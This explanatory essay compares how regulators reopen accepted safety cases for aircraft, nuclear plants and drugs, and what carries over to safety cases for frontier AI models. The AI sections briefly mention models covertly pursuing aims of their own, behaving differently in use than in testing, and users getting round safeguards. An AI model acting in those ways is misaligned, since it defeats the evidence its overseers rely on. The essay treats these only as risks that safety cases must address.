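# Reopening accepted safety cases in nuclear, aviation and drug regulation, and what carries over to AI models

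## What it means to reopen an accepted safety case

Reopening an accepted safety case means judging it again, because of new evidence, new standards or the passing of time, and deciding what should happen to the product. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines must decide whether a product is safe before they have seen much of it in use. The company presents an argument and evidence, the regulator accepts them, and the product goes into service. Sometimes experience then contradicts part of what the regulator accepted. Developers of advanced AI models have begun to write similar safety arguments, and the same problem arises for models that people already use.

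The batteries of the Boeing 787 are a clear example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approved the airliner in August 2011. Its existing rules did not deal adequately with large lithium-ion batteries, so it had written nine special requirements for them. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs Boeing's argument that the batteries were safe. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could make a battery cell vent with fire, and it required a design in which an overcharge would be expected only once in a billion flight hours. It estimated that a cell would vent, with or without fire, about once in 10 million flight hours. It based this estimate on about 14,000 industrial cells made by the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. Boeing relied partly on a single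 test from 2006 to predict the effects of an internal short circuit. GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a preproduction battery, and the cell smoked while its neighbours warmed up without venting. Boeing inferred that a short circuit would stay within one cell.

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. Cells had vented in both batteries. The 787s in service had flown fewer than 52,000 hours in total, and Boeing's estimated venting rate implied about 0.005 ventings in that time. The NTSB ruled out overcharging as the cause in Boston. One cell had short-circuited internally, and the overheating spread to the other seven. The FAA had accepted a safety argument that assumed only overcharging could cause a fire,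 and the Boston fire contradicted that assumption.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), divides the reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a verifiable assertion. ONR's example is that reactor fuel will hold in its fission products in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. The evidence might include calculations, test results and operating experience. The argument connects the evidence to the claim and states the assumptions, for instance that the fuel will never get hotter than it did in the tests.

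A defeater is a finding or doubt that, if it stands, undermines a claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the requirement that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

Some defeaters give a reason to believe that the claim is false, while others only give a reason to doubt it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls these rebutting and undercutting defeaters, and the 787 had both. The two battery failures rebutted Boeing's estimate of how often cells would vent. An undercutting defeater was that GS Yuasa's analysis did not compare the way industry used its 14,000 cells, or their surroundings, with conditions on an aircraft. A reviewer could have raised this before the aircraft carried passengers.

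An undercutting defeater is awkward for a regulator because the claim may still be true. Whether the product stays in use then depends on who has to prove what. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has grounds to withdraw an approval if data show that a drug is unsafe, or if new evidence, taken together with the old, reveals that the drug "is not shown to be safe". On that wording, the FDA can act without proof of harm if it finds that the original proof of safety no longer holds.

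An accepted safety case can still contain doubts. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a method for building safety cases, Assurance 2.0, in 2021. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under this method the main claim has no support until the team has either dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Whoever accepts the case therefore also accepts the doubts that the team judged tolerable. Reopening it can mean adding a new doubt or finding that the team dismissed an old one too easily. To check an old dismissal, reviewers need to know the original team's reasoning, and often they cannot find it. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and concluded that teams document defeaters inconsistently and poorly. They add that staff turnover makes earlier reasoning hard to revisit.

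### Three regimes with different names for the same thing

Only some regimes use the term "safety case". In British nuclear regulation, a site licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. An aircraft manufacturer instead obtains a type certificate, which approves the design that every aircraft of a model must follow. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the applicant must meet the airworthiness requirements or provide an equivalent level of safety for any it does not meet, and no feature may make the aircraft unsafe for its category. A drug company needs approval from the FDA, which weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. The statute (available on govinfo) requires the application to include full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe.

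The three regimes can still be compared because in each one a company submits evidence that a product is acceptable for a stated use, and a regulator gives permission based on it. That argument and evidence make up the accepted case, whatever the regime calls it. The permission also tends to last. A type certificate stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). FDA oversight continues for as long as a drug is on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. A British nuclear operator has to keep a valid safety case through every stage of a plant's life, including dismantling. All three regulators therefore need a way to reverse a judgement that would otherwise stand indefinitely.

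The three fields, however, define "safe enough" differently. A British nuclear operator must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, which takes into account the cost and difficulty of a further safeguard. The test for an aircraft's type certificate does not obviously consider the benefits of flying. Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks, so a newly discovered harm need not end a drug's approval if patients have no better treatment. The drug might stay on sale with a stronger warning, even if a comparable hazard would ground an aircraft.

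### The four parts of a reopening

A reopening begins with a trigger, which is the event, date or threshold that obliges someone to look at the case again. The regulator, the company or both then assess the new evidence against what the regulator accepted earlier. Their response can be as mild as a notice to users or as severe as withdrawing the product. The product then either returns to normal use, usually on conditions, or leaves the market or site for good.

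Two battery failures close together led the FAA to reopen the 787's safety case. The FAA announced a review of the aircraft's critical systems four days after the first failure, a fire in Boston. On the day of the second, it ordered US operators to modify the battery system before any further flight, which grounded the US fleet. It approved Boeing's plan for certifying a redesigned battery system in March 2013, and in April it allowed the aircraft to fly again once operators had installed the new system.

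The parts do not always come in that order. The FAA grounded the 787 before investigators had explained the failures, and let it return nineteen months before the NTSB adopted its final report. It could allow the return because the new safety argument no longer depended on the failed premise that short circuits would stay small. Boeing added insulation between the cells and changed the charging limits, which made a failure less likely to start or spread. It also sealed each battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft, so that heat and gas would escape overboard if a battery failed. The rest of the design kept its approval. A joint FAA and Boeing team reviewed the whole aircraft and reported in 2014 that it was soundly designed, although Boeing was reviewing its own work.

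A safety case can also contain the trigger for reopening it. The case for reactor 3 at Hunterston B, a Scottish nuclear power station, set an operational limit of 350 cracks in the graphite bricks of the core. The BBC's *Over 350 cracks found in Hunterston B nuclear reactor* quotes ONR's conclusion that the reactor had passed the limit. ONR said in the same statement that the case showed a significant margin beyond 350 and that operation had been safe. The limit thus worked as an early warning. ONR (2020) later allowed the reactor to return to service for only about six months of operation, after assessing a safety case from its operator, EDF.

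### What an AI safety case argues

The idea has spread to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with four components: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence, and a scope within which the argument holds. In the paper's example, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. As in other industries, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

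A safety case for an AI model can argue that the model cannot do the harm, that it would not do it, or that safeguards would stop it. Each argument relies on different evidence, and different findings would defeat it. An argument from inability relies on tests for dangerous capabilities, and it fails if someone later gets the model to do what the testers could not. Safeguards such as filters and monitoring no longer support the case once users find a reliable way round them. The claim that a model would not cause harm is perhaps the hardest to support, because a model may behave differently in use than in testing. Developers can combine these arguments, so if one fails, the assessment has to establish how well the others support the case. Some developers instead write risk reports, which cover much the same ground with less formal structure.

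In Buhl and colleagues' illustration, an imaginary developer allows for one year of improvement from better prompting and better software around the model, and for a certain amount of additional training. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer must prepare a new safety case. This works like the crack limit at Hunterston B, though cracks are much easier to count than improvements in capability. Buhl and colleagues present this as a sketch and do not claim that a real case along these lines would be sound.

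Other companies may also build on the developer's case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a robotics firm that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. They use Google DeepMind's existing case on scheming (the risk that a model covertly pursues aims of its own) as a component of the firm's case. An outside team has since reviewed DeepMind's case. If a developer's case fails, every customer's case that depends on it also needs to be re-examined.

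### A document for the system's whole life

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In established safety engineering, they say, a safety case is "a through-life document" that engineers start at the beginning of development and maintain until they take the system out of service. The AI literature concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to release. One of its founding papers, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), explicitly focuses on deployment decisions and ties the case to a "deployment window".

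They compare AI with aerospace, where tests matter, including tests of what happens when a bird strikes an engine part, but an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in testing. On this view, a developer who examines a finished model and finds nothing wrong has shown much less. Feakins and colleagues add that advocates of AI safety cases appeal to the record of safety cases in other industries, which supports their argument only if AI developers adopt the methods as well as the name.

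The criticism is fair about emphasis but weaker than it sounds. Buhl and colleagues mention cases that developers update throughout a system's life, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI proposals often include monitoring after release. Practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for this. Many of the choices that Feakins and colleagues want recorded, such as which data to leave out of training, are made before release. They insist that safety evaluation continues after release, but they do not specify which findings should oblige a developer to rework the case for a model in use.

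Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned in 2008 of safety case "shelf-ware", a case that its owners put on a shelf and never touch again. Feakins and colleagues see a related danger of "paper safety", where writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 service personnel. An independent review found that operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original Nimrod safety case existed. ONR repeats this finding in its guidance and adds that full access to the case was possible from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer's offices.

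It is hard to see how anyone could have reopened that case in time, because the people best placed to notice that a premise had failed did not know what the premises were. AI developers could end up in the same position for different reasons. Barrett and colleagues point to the pressure to release models quickly and to the growing use of AI to generate safety documents, which can look coherent even when no person understands the argument in them.

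Long experience does not seem to solve the problem. Britain's nuclear industry has had formal safety cases since 1965, and ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) still describes an effort to turn them back into documents that operators actively use. British nuclear licences also address the problem by requiring operators to review their safety cases periodically, even if nothing has gone wrong. ONR expects a review at least every ten years unless there is a robust justification for a longer gap.

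## Scheduled re-examination of nuclear plants

A periodic safety review (PSR) is a full re-examination of a nuclear plant against current standards and knowledge. Many countries besides Britain expect one about every ten years. The usual procedure comes from *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-25), a guide the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued in 2013. The guide isn't legally binding, so each country decides how much of it to make compulsory.

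### Why the trigger is a date

Routine inspections and special reviews after incidents remain the main way of keeping a plant safe, and a PSR does not replace them. But they tend to deal with one thing at a time. An incident review starts from the incident, and an engineer assessing a modification considers whether that modification is safe. Meanwhile, pipes and cables age, standards change, experienced staff retire and people build houses near the site, and any of these changes can happen without setting off an alarm. The IAEA justifies the ten-year interval by listing changes of this kind that are likely within a decade.

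Suppose a plant makes several small modifications over ten years, each adding equipment that draws on the same electrical supply. Each may be acceptable when an engineer checks it, but together they may use up the spare capacity that the original safety case relied on. Under SSG-25, reviewers have to examine the combined effect of all the modifications, including the load on electrical supplies and the demand for cooling water after a shutdown.

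The IAEA also warns that a longer gap between reviews could delay the discovery of important problems, and that the operator could lose the knowledge of people who worked on the previous review. First reviews at older plants have revealed design documents that did not match the plant as it stood, or incomplete records of what the designers had intended the equipment to withstand. The operator then has to reconstruct those records before anyone can judge the plant against them. The Nimrod's operators had a worse version of this problem. A fixed review date at least means that someone has to check the records.

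### How a review proceeds

The operator carries out the review and the regulator checks it. They first agree on a "basis document", which sets the scope, the standards to apply and the method for ranking findings. It also sets cut-off dates, after which reviewers will not consider new standards or information. Several teams work in parallel, and without a cut-off they could judge different versions of the plant against different rules. But anything learned after the cut-off has to wait for some other process. The IAEA makes one firm exception. If reviewers find an immediate and significant risk to workers, the public or the environment, the operator must act at once. The review should take no more than three years, and normally less after the first one.

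SSG-25 divides the work into 14 "safety factors" in five groups:

| Group | Safety factors |
|---|---|
| The plant | Plant design; actual condition of structures and equipment; equipment qualification (evidence that equipment will work in the conditions where the plant needs it); ageing |
| Safety analysis | Deterministic safety analysis (whether the plant can withstand specified faults); probabilistic safety assessment (how likely accidents are); hazard analysis (fires, floods, earthquakes and similar threats) |
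| Performance and experience | Safety performance; use of experience from other plants and of research findings |
| Management | Organisation, management system and safety culture; procedures; human factors; emergency planning |
| Environment | Radiological impact on the environment |

To assess plant design, reviewers go clause by clause through the current standards in the basis document, note where the design falls short and judge how much each shortfall matters. They pay particular attention to defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several independent layers of protection, so that if one fails the next can still prevent harm. An older plant might have two backup pumps in one room, where a single fire could disable both. The operator may have broken no rule, because the design met the standards of its time. Reviewers also check that the operator still holds the documents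 that explain the design and has updated them after every change.

The review of actual condition covers the equipment as it is now, because a pipe can corrode even if its design is sound. Reviewers use maintenance records, test results, inspections and walks through the plant to establish whether each important item will keep working until the next review. They look for obsolete equipment that has no direct substitute. They also check that the records are accurate, and if data are missing, the operator may have to run special tests to produce them.

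Once the teams have finished their fourteen separate reviews, a mixed group carries out a "global assessment" of whether the plant as a whole is fit to keep running. The group must include some people who took no part in the earlier reviews. It looks for problems that were missed because they fell between two teams' areas, and for shortcomings that are tolerable individually but not in combination. It also considers whether the plant's strengths compensate for its shortcomings. In IAEA's example, a plant has no automatic protection against a slow and very unlikely fault, but good procedures and a reliable response from the operators might make up for this, temporarily or even permanently. The group can use estimates of accident probability to compare options, but IAEA advises against deciding on numbers alone.

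The global assessment is probably the step where an operator could most easily judge its own plant too leniently, since it can usually find some strength to set against a weakness. SSG-25 offers some protection by requiring the operator to settle its method for ranking improvements before the global assessment begins, to assess the risk from any shortcoming it leaves in place, and to justify continued operation.

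The operator then writes a plan that gives each improvement a priority and a date, and its senior managers commit the money and staff. The IAEA expects most of the work to be complete long before the next review. The regulator examines the reports, sometimes with its own calculations, and discusses changes to the plan with the operator. It also decides whether its basis for licensing the plant is still valid. The operator makes the improvements after the review has formally ended, so the regulator has to track them and be told about significant delays.

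The legal weight of a periodic safety review varies. WENRA's *Periodic Safety Review process for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), a statement by western European nuclear regulators, explains that a review may support a decision on renewing a licence or on running a plant beyond its planned life. In other cases the regulator checks the review as part of ordinary oversight, without making a formal decision. Most countries give the public no role in the regulator's check. WENRA defends this by arguing that the review is a technical self-assessment for which the operator should remain fully responsible. The point about responsibility is fair, but excluding the public leaves outsiders dependent on the regulator to notice if an operator has judged itself too leniently.

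### Which gaps the operator must close

Few old plants could meet every modern standard. IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, which sets requirements for new designs, says that applying all of them to existing plants might not be practicable. It says existing plants should instead be compared with current standards, for example during a periodic review. The operator must then make any "reasonably practicable" improvements.

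Under SSG-25, the operator sorts the shortcomings into those that need an improvement, those that could be improved but don't need to be, and those with no reasonable and practicable remedy. It must justify this sorting and seek the regulator's agreement. To decide what is practicable, it considers how much safety an improvement would add, how long the work would take and how many years the plant would operate with it. A cooling system that takes four years to install could make sense at a plant with 25 years left, but very little at one that will close in five. If the operator finds no practicable remedy, it must record the reasons and check again after a suitable period whether one has become available.

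If the risk is unacceptable, the relevant operations have to stop until the operator has made the change or put adequate interim measures in place, whether or not the change is practicable. The practicability test therefore applies only to improvements at a plant that is already safe enough to run. It still leaves a lot to judgement, because the operator can rank improvements by calculation, cost-benefit analysis, engineering judgement or a mixture of these. Two competent regulators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same improvement.

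### The 2025 draft revision

The IAEA is revising SSG-25, and its 2025 draft, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* (DS535), makes this boundary clearer. The draft keeps much the same procedure and the same 14 factors, with a few renamed, but it separates "corrective actions" from "safety improvements". If a plant might not comply with its existing licensing basis (the requirements and commitments on which its licence rests), the operator has to act immediately, even if the review is unfinished. The operator applies the practicability test to improvements that go beyond that basis. SSG-25 groups both kinds of shortcoming together as negative findings.

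Other changes widen what reviewers have to consider. The draft adds two reasons for the ten-year interval: lessons from major events at other nuclear or industrial sites, and hazards that change over time. Reviewers would consider how climate change affects the design and reassess any exemptions from technical codes that the regulator had accepted earlier. Reassessing them seems sensible, because an old exemption is easy to forget. In the global assessment, reviewers would check whether the plant has "practically eliminated" accidents that cause large or early releases of radioactive material. They would also look for wider deficiencies that appear only when several related shortcomings are considered together.

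The draft also covers some plants that SSG-25, the 2013 guide, hardly considered. Operators would preferably review identical reactor modules at a site together, even if the modules started up in different years. They could not lengthen the interval between reviews merely because a reactor refuels less often. The draft adds guidance on reviews for plants that have closed or are being dismantled, a phase for which SSG-25 said a PSR might not be suitable.

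DS535 was still an unpublished draft in August 2025. *IAEA Safety Standards Series (NUSSC)* (2025), a list kept by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, put it at Step 8, when IAEA member states send comments. Some other drafts on the list had reached Step 13 and were still unpublished. In December 2025, WENRA was still citing SSG-25 as the guidance regulators use to check a review.

### Britain's Licence Condition 15

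Licence Condition 15 of the British nuclear site licence requires the operator to have a proper system for re-examining its safety cases at regular intervals, and to use it. It also allows ONR to direct an operator to carry out a review and report the results. ONR expects a review every ten years, but the condition does not specify that interval. British site licences do not run for a fixed term, so the review serves some of the purposes of licence renewal in other countries.

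Britain's test of reasonable practicability is also stricter than the phrase suggests. An operator can reject a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

The first review of Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast, shows the kind of problem these reviews can find. *Evaluation and Analysis of A Few International Periodic Safety Review Summary Reports* (Chopra, Diercks and colleagues, 2013) summarises the British regulator's 2006 assessment. Workers could not normally reach parts of the station's electrical earthing system, and the operator had no plans to inspect them. The regulator considered the earthing important to the equipment that protects the electrical systems, so it required the operator to inspect those parts too. The review also identified coastal erosion near the plant as an issue, and a steering group took charge of the surveys. Neither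 problem was an emergency, and both could have gone on for years without causing an incident that would prompt an investigation.

### The American alternative

The United States does not require periodic safety reviews. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first licenses a plant for 40 years and can renew the licence for up to 20 years at a time, with no set limit on the number of renewals. Between licensing decisions, it relies on continuous oversight. Inspectors based at the plants make daily checks, specialists examine particular areas, and the NRC tracks performance indicators through its Reactor Oversight Process. It can change a licence's requirements by issuing an order or a new regulation, but a backfit rule limits the improvements it can impose on existing plants. Renewal reviews concentrate on the ageing of long-lived passive parts, such as vessels and pipes. The NRC's *The United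 States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, still lists the oversight process and licence renewal among the national programmes.

In SSG-25, the IAEA accepts that a continuous programme of this kind can achieve the same outcomes as a periodic review if its scope, frequency, depth and rigour are good enough. It also lets the operator deal with problems as they arise instead of facing a large programme of corrective work all at once. In practice the two systems do not match exactly. In a comparison prepared for a visiting IAEA team in 2010, which Chopra and colleagues reproduce in part, the NRC acknowledged that US plants did not have to update their probabilistic safety assessments. In a periodic review, the operator has to check whether that assessment still reflects the plant.

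The visiting team of 20 senior experts suggested that the NRC learn from other countries' periodic reviews. The NRC responded with a small pilot and hired Argonne National Laboratory, where Chopra and colleagues read 14 documents from nine countries. They found that most of the countries based their rules partly on American codes and guidance, and that many of the technical problems, including several kinds of cracking, had already occurred at US plants.

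They also found ageing problems missing from the NRC's main guidance on ageing for licence renewal. At Olkiluoto in Finland, a valve on a steam line failed because the permanent magnet that held it open had weakened over time. Seals in some of the plant's emergency diesel generators had become brittle, and with further deterioration several generators could have simultaneously failed to start. A South Korean review found a need for a plan to maintain the sealants in watertight and blast-proof doors.

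This evidence is limited. The Olkiluoto valve had already failed, so the periodic review may only have recorded a problem that ordinary operation had exposed. The documents generally gave too little information to judge how much each problem mattered for safety. Chopra and colleagues also worked from regulators' assessments, nearly all in translation, rather than from the operators' own reviews. The study does not show that American plants were less safe, but it suggests that periodic reviews are useful to people elsewhere because they collect a decade of small findings in one place.

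### Corrosion at Civaux

The French fleet is a harder test of what a schedule adds. French reactors have a long outage every ten years, alongside the periodic review, and Civaux 1 had its outage in 2021. Inspectors used ultrasound to examine welds in the pipes of the safety injection system, which supplies water to the reactor if it loses coolant. They were looking for thermal fatigue, the cracking that repeated heating and cooling can cause, but found stress corrosion cracking. This occurs when a susceptible metal is under tension in a corrosive environment, and it can crack a pipe that otherwise looks sound.

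The industry already knew about stress corrosion. Chopra and colleagues mention that Olkiluoto's two reactors needed more than 200 metres of new stainless steel piping because of it in the 1980s. But those are boiling water reactors, with different water chemistry, and EDF, which operates France's nuclear plants, had not expected stress corrosion in these pipes at Civaux.

EDF shut down the three other reactors of the same design, Civaux 2 and the two at Chooz. EDF then found similar cracking at Penly 1, which belongs to a different series. It reviewed ultrasonic records from earlier outages to decide where to look next, and took more reactors offline for inspection and repair during 2022. French nuclear output fell sharply that year. The corrosion was a major reason, although maintenance that EDF had postponed during the pandemic also kept reactors out of service.

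France's standard designs made EDF's discovery of a flaw in one Civaux reactor more expensive, because it gave the company reason to doubt every other reactor with the same pipes. Standard designs normally make reviews cheaper because similar reactors can be covered together, as 34 were in the French reports in the Argonne study.

Routine monitoring had missed the cracks because instruments in a running plant can detect leaks, and a crack that has not gone through the pipe wall does not leak. Finding such a crack requires shutting down the reactor and examining the weld. The ten-year outage provided the time and the access. The inspectors were looking for a different defect, and by luck their method could also reveal this one.

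Civaux is better evidence for scheduled physical inspection than for periodic review as a whole. Comparing the design documents with modern standards would not have revealed the cracks. The NRC also requires American plants to inspect their welds on a schedule, so a country without periodic reviews could have made the same discovery. Either system can find such a defect if its inspection schedule includes parts that nobody suspects.

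## New hazard evidence between nuclear reviews

New evidence about a hazard can arrive at any time in the ten years between periodic reviews, and it is often incomplete. For example, an engineer might use a disputed model for a calculation, or a laboratory might test steel that may not behave like the steel in the reactor. The operator and the regulator then have to decide whether the plant can keep running while they find out more.

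### A tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) began building the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast in 1967. It designed the plant for a tsunami of at most 3.1 metres, the height of the wave that a 1960 earthquake in Chile had sent to a nearby port. According to the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident, the designers had no records of tsunamis from the part of the Japan Trench off the plant, where one tectonic plate slides under another. The designers took this lack of records as support for the low figure.

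In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunamis, and the power companies adopted it. The method relied on historical records and assumed that no earthquake along the trench off Fukushima would cause a tsunami. In the same year the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, proposed a model in which an earthquake there could cause one.

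TEPCO tried the government model in April and May 2008, while checking its plants against new earthquake guidelines. It assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima and calculated that the wave would reach about 15 metres at the plant, enough to flood the main buildings. The newspaper article *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant* gives the estimate as 15.7 metres, a figure cited by plaintiffs suing the company. In June, employees told a top executive that a tsunami of more than 10 metres could swamp the plant, according to Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008*. In a document for an internal meeting that September, staff described measures against a higher tsunami as "indispensable".

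The estimate did not change the plant's accepted basis. TEPCO later said it considered the calculation hypothetical, because the civil engineers' method included no tsunami source off Fukushima and nobody had yet settled how to model one. It asked the society to review the question, and the review was still under way in March 2011. In 2009 TEPCO repeated the accepted calculation with newer seabed and tide data, got 6.1 metres, and raised the motors of some cooling pumps. It took no interim measures against the higher estimate, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not tell it to.

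Experts did disagree, as TEPCO said, but their disagreement did not support the lower figure, because the accepted method had excluded the dangerous earthquake by assumption. The 2008 calculation was an undercutting defeater, because it removed much of the reason for believing that a 15-metre wave wouldn't come, though it didn't prove that one would. TEPCO could have acted on that doubt before anyone resolved it, for instance by protecting the emergency diesel generators from flooding.

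The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the result of a parliamentary inquiry with power to demand documents, found that Japanese operators had no legal duty to reassess the tsunami hazard. The 2006 guidelines covered tsunamis only briefly and in general terms. The check against those guidelines was due in June 2009, but TEPCO privately moved its deadline to January 2016. The inquiry also found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA published nothing about its evaluations of the tsunami defences and kept no records of them, so outsiders could not know that the accepted figure was in doubt.

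On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of about the calculated height over the site. The flood disabled the emergency power supply and the cooling pumps, and the fuel in three reactors melted. TEPCO's calculation was close partly by luck, since it had assumed a much smaller earthquake. But a wave well short of 15 metres could also have flooded the buildings, so the case for interim protection did not depend on the exact height.

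The parliamentary inquiry called the accident "manmade" and its direct causes foreseeable. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, which had resisted new rules because they might interrupt operations or weaken its position in lawsuits. The IAEA was milder, concluding that nobody had systematically reassessed the plant's exposure to external hazards, and that operators should re-evaluate safety periodically and promptly correct or compensate for any problems they find. The parliamentary inquiry thought the earthquake might have damaged safety equipment before the tsunami arrived, while the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had affected the main safety features. But both described much the same failure over the tsunami risk, in which TEPCO and NISA had the evidence and let a request for further study replace a decision.

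### Flaws in the steel at Doel 3 and Tihange 2

Belgium's regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), faced a more technical problem in 2012. In June, inspectors used ultrasound to examine Doel 3's reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel vessel that holds the reactor core. They were looking for cracks under its inner lining, a problem already known at the French plant Tricastin, but instead detected thousands of flaws deeper in the steel. In September they found similar flaws at Tihange 2, which has a vessel of the same design.

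The most likely explanation was hydrogen flaking, in which hydrogen trapped in the steel during manufacture causes small internal cracks. Nearly all the flaws lay roughly parallel to the vessel's surface, so the pressure inside does little to pull them open. The operator, Electrabel, kept both reactors shut down with the fuel removed and prepared new safety cases.

A central question in those cases was how brittle the steel would become. Years of radiation raise the temperature below which a vessel's steel can fracture in a brittle way. If cold water then reaches a hot vessel in an emergency, a flaw that would be harmless in tough steel may start to grow. Electrabel used a standard French formula to predict how far the threshold temperature would rise, and added a 50°C margin in case flakes made the steel more brittle. FANC judged the margin cautious, based on theory and tests on unirradiated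 flaked steel. In May 2013 it approved restarting both reactors and required Electrabel to test irradiated flaked steel afterwards.

Electrabel had no flaked sample from either vessel, so it used VB395, a steel shell made for a French steam generator. The manufacturer had rejected the shell because it contained flakes. In February 2014 a Belgian research reactor exposed samples of the shell to as much radiation as a vessel would receive in more than 40 years. The steel became considerably more brittle than the formula predicted, even with its margin. A separate check that month suggested that the ultrasonic inspections had not measured the flaws accurately. In March Electrabel shut both reactors down ahead of their planned outages.

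The failed premise was that a 50°C margin covered the effect of radiation on flaked steel. The obvious explanation was that flakes made steel more sensitive to radiation, which would have been a serious problem for both vessels. To test this, Electrabel ran three more irradiation campaigns and found a block of flaked steel, known as KS02, left over from a German research programme. KS02 behaved as predicted. In both KS02 and VB395, samples containing flakes were about as tough as samples taken from between the flakes. The flakes were therefore unlikely to be the cause, and VB395 looked like an unusual piece of steel.

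Nobody established why it was unusual. FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015) describes how Electrabel dealt with this gap. It replaced the 50°C margin with a formula that assumes both vessels share the unexplained weakness of VB395. In simplified form, the temperature below which the steel may be brittle is:

T = T₀ + 10°C + R + V + M

T₀ is the value for the new steel, and the 10°C allows for zones where impurities collected during casting. R is the increase from radiation that the standard formula predicts. V is the extra increase seen in VB395, and M is a margin for uncertainty in the other terms. R and V both grow as the vessel receives more radiation.

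FANC's technical subsidiary, Bel V, thought the vessels were probably free of the VB395 problem, but wrote that the claim "does not rely on a sound and well-reasoned demonstration". It accepted the new formula anyway, because the formula doesn't depend on the claim. The 787 had returned to service on similar reasoning, with a design that would contain a battery fire whatever started it.

FANC also appointed nine international experts to review the method. Eight had no major concerns, but the ninth argued that the starting value T₀ might be too optimistic for the zones with the most flaws. FANC partly agreed and told Electrabel in May 2015 that the formula was not yet acceptable. Electrabel then added the 10°C term. FANC used the dissent well by having the specific objection answered instead of relying on the eight-to-one majority.

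The new ultrasonic inspections found many more flaws than in 2012, and larger ones. FANC attributed the increase mainly to more sensitive equipment and lower reporting thresholds. When inspectors applied the same settings to both datasets, they found no evidence that the flaws had grown. FANC conceded that the reactors had run too briefly between the inspections to prove that the flaws were stable. Electrabel calculated that more than 99.75% of the flaw configurations were harmless under very cautious assumptions, and a more detailed analysis cleared the rest. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States repeated the calculations for FANC with its own software and reached the same overall conclusion.

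On 17 November 2015, FANC allowed both reactors to restart and run until they reached 40 years of operation. Electrabel had to inspect the vessels again after the next fuel cycle and at least every three years after that. The next inspections revealed additional flaw indications, which the company attributed to changed inspection conditions, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The first restart is probably the weak point in this history. The reactors ran for about nine months on a premise that nobody had tested on irradiated flaked steel, even though FANC knew it needed testing. In FANC's favour, the follow-up test had a deadline, Electrabel carried it out, and the company shut the reactors down within weeks of a bad preliminary result. None of this was true of TEPCO's request for further study.

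### The crack limit at Hunterston B

The safety case for the reactor at Hunterston B included a trigger for reopening it, a limit of 350 cracked graphite bricks. Each reactor there has about 3,000 bricks, which form the channels for the fuel and the control rods. Radiation makes the bricks shrink and eventually crack. If enough of them crack and move, the channels could become too distorted for the control rods to enter the core during an earthquake, when operators would need them to shut the reactor down.

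In the safety case, EDF, the operator, had analysed the core with 700 cracked bricks, which it called the damage tolerance level, and concluded that it would still work safely. The case also set a lower operational limit of 350 to leave a margin. When inspectors found in March 2018 that reactor 3 had passed the operational limit, EDF kept it shut. Its predictions had been wrong because they left out the fact that a cracked brick can press on its neighbours and crack them too.

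In August 2020 ONR accepted a revised case that raised the tolerance level from 700 to 1,331. The revised case had no operational limit on the number of cracks. EDF instead predicted the state of the core after six months and twelve months of running, and limited the case to six months. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) compares the prediction with the new tolerance level for each type of damage:

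| Cracked bricks | Predicted after six months | New tolerance level |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 781 | 1,331 |
| One crack, open 6–12 mm | 109 | 831 |
| One crack, open more than 12 mm | 22 | 200 |
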